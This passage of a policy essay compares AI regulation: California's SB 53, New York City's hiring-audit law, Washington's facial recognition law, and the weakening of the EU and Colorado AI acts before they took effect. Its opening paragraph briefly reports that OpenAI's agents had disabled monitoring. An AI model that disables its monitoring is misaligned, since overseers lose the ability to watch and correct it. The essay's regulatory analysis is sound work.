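The case also gives some support to Dickens's hope that disclosure will lead to stronger action. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 did not require it to, so that disclosure can't be credited to the law.

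### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, has a longer record than SB 53, which is too new to show what happens to a weak AI law over several years. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool, but it doesn't have to stop using a tool that does badly.

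Enforcement began in July 2023. Lucas Wright and others then had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. In their 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, they reported finding audits from only 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. City officials had written rules that limited the law to tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that test, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that an employer had broken the law or that the law did not apply.

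The New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department waited for complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies.

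By the time of that review, the law was four years old and the council had not strengthened it. The comptroller mainly recommended better enforcement of the existing duties. A 2024 Illinois law on AI in employment required employers to notify workers but did not adopt the city's audit requirement.

There is little sign that Local Law 144 blocked anything stronger either, since no stricter city bill was close to passing, and the law mostly stayed in place. Responsible Care became stricter after researchers used public pollution data to show that it was failing. In New York, the law was supposed to produce the data, but employers could avoid producing it by deciding that they were exempt. The frontier AI laws are better in this respect because the developers they cover are few and well known, but a company still initially decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

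### Washington's facial recognition law

In March 2020, Governor Jay Inslee signed Washington State's facial recognition law, the precedent that Brennan and colleagues cited. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, which supported the law. Civil liberties groups, including the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted a moratorium on government use of the technology.

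The law required more than disclosure. A public agency had to announce its plans, publish a report on how it would use the technology, and hear from the public before starting. Trained staff had to review any decision with serious consequences for a person, and suppliers had to let outsiders test their systems for accuracy and bias. Police generally needed a warrant for continuous surveillance or real-time identification.

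Advocates of a statewide moratorium in Washington tried again in 2021, but their bill failed. In the same period, Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission, and Maine banned most government uses. Washington might have done the same without its 2020 law. But Microsoft is based in Washington and would have opposed a ban there in any case, so the comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect.

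King County, which contains Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, prohibited its own departments from using facial recognition in June 2021, and voters in the city of Bellingham approved a ban that November. Both bans were possible because the state law did not bar local governments from adopting stricter rules. The state law may have helped to displace a statewide ban, but the campaign continued and stronger rules remained possible.

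SB 53, by contrast, overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois also reserves the subject to the state. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, therefore can't do what King County did. This probably does little harm, because cities are poorly placed to regulate frontier models, but it means both state laws set small ceilings of their own on local rules.

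### Strong laws weakened before they took effect

The European Union and Colorado began with more demanding laws. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers, banks, schools and police use to make decisions about people. A company must manage such a system's risks, check its data, provide for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026.

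In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and many countries had been slow to appoint regulators. European businesses had also campaigned for a pause, and the Commission was trying to reduce the cost of its digital laws.

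Some of the delay is hard to object to, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. But part of its effect is permanent, because the act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

The postponement covered only part of the act. The act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those developer duties matter more for catastrophic risks from frontier models than the duties the EU postponed.

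Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies that used the systems had to assess their effects and give people a way to appeal. Polis had reservations when he signed the law and urged legislators to revise it before its planned start in February 2026.

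Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to revise the state's AI act in 2025, so they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The original act never applied to anyone, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination or burdened businesses as much as feared. It had not spread to other states either. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

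Anyone comparing a weak bill with a strong one should therefore allow for the chance that legislators will weaken the strong one after passing it. In the earlier example, a testing law was worth 100 and had a 20% chance of passing. If there is an even chance that legislators later cut it back to a law worth 10, its expected value once passed falls to 55, and holding out for it is worth 11 instead of 20. Adopting a disclosure law worth 5 then makes sense as long as the testing law's chance of passing stays above 12%. The legislator can accept a drop of up to eight percentage points, almost twice as much as before.

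A disclosure law should be discounted in the same way if opponents have time to attack it before it takes effect. Colorado gave them 21 months between signature and the original start date, and the EU gave them two years. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.
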